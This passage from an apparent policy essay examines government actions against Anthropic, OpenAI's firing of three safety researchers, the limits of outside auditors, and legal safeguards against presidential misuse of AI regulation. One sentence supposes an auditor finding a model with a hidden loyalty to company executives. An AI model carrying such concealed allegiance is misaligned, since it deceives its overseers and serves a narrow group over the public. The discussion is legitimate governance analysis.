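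Lin's ruling also depended on the government's unusual openness about its motives. She ruled against the ban largely because officials had publicly attacked Anthropic for its "arrogance" and its views, and she rejected the company's separate claim that the president had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products. A president who gave the same order quietly and cited a technical reason would be much harder to stop.

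Congress did less. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees why it is excluding a supplier. Hegseth's letters to the committees didn't describe any milder measures he had considered, although the law allows an exclusion only when milder ones aren't reasonably available. Congress could narrow both laws, but if the president vetoed the bill, it would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

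Employees can object even when their employer won't. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their companies' competitor, in the Washington case. Dissent inside a company is riskier. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

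The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Either way, the firings may make other employees more reluctant to speak to auditors, who learn a great deal from them.

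Outside auditors do even less to restrain governments. None of the accord's four dated goals concerns how the government itself uses AI. An auditor hired by OpenAI might discover that a model had a hidden loyalty to the company's executives, but would have no right to examine a version the army had modified for its own use.

### Laws that restrain companies without empowering a leader

A regulator that can block dangerous models can also block a rival's model, or threaten to block a model until its developer removes a restriction the president dislikes. All three bills would give this power to the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. A weak regulator would be harder to abuse in this way but would leave the companies unchecked. Congress can write the law to reduce this conflict, and the Anthropic cases suggest which provisions matter most.

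The most valuable limits would be those on the government itself. The Pentagon asked for permission to do anything lawful, so the law determined what it could do with any supplier's AI. If Congress banned mass AI surveillance of Americans, an "all lawful uses" contract would exclude it, and the Pentagon couldn't get around the ban by switching suppliers. A secret programme could still break the law, so Congress would also need inspectors with access to the government's own AI systems.

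Narrow definitions would also help, since the word "adversary" protected Anthropic in California, while the broader "any person" left it exposed in Washington. A law on dangerous models could list the abilities that justify blocking a model, such as helping to make biological weapons, and rule out blocking it over the developer's opinions or contract terms. The list would have to be easy to update, because nobody can foresee every dangerous ability.

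Both laws the Pentagon relied on required written findings and a search for milder measures. Judge Lin found nothing in the record showing which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely without examining each use. These requirements therefore do little unless a court has to check the government's reasons closely.

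Emergency powers need an end date. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon postpone a supplier's chance to respond when the need is urgent, and Anthropic did not get its final answer until 3 June, three months after its exclusion. Congress could instead make emergency orders expire after 30 days unless a judge renewed them. Companies would then get a prompt hearing, and the government could still stop a dangerous model on the first day.

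Forethought applies the same idea to a government-led AI project. It suggests that several democracies run the project together under an agreement they must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. The countries behind the satellite network Intelsat once did this. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. However, if the project had already built superintelligence, a leader who controlled it might refuse to renegotiate.
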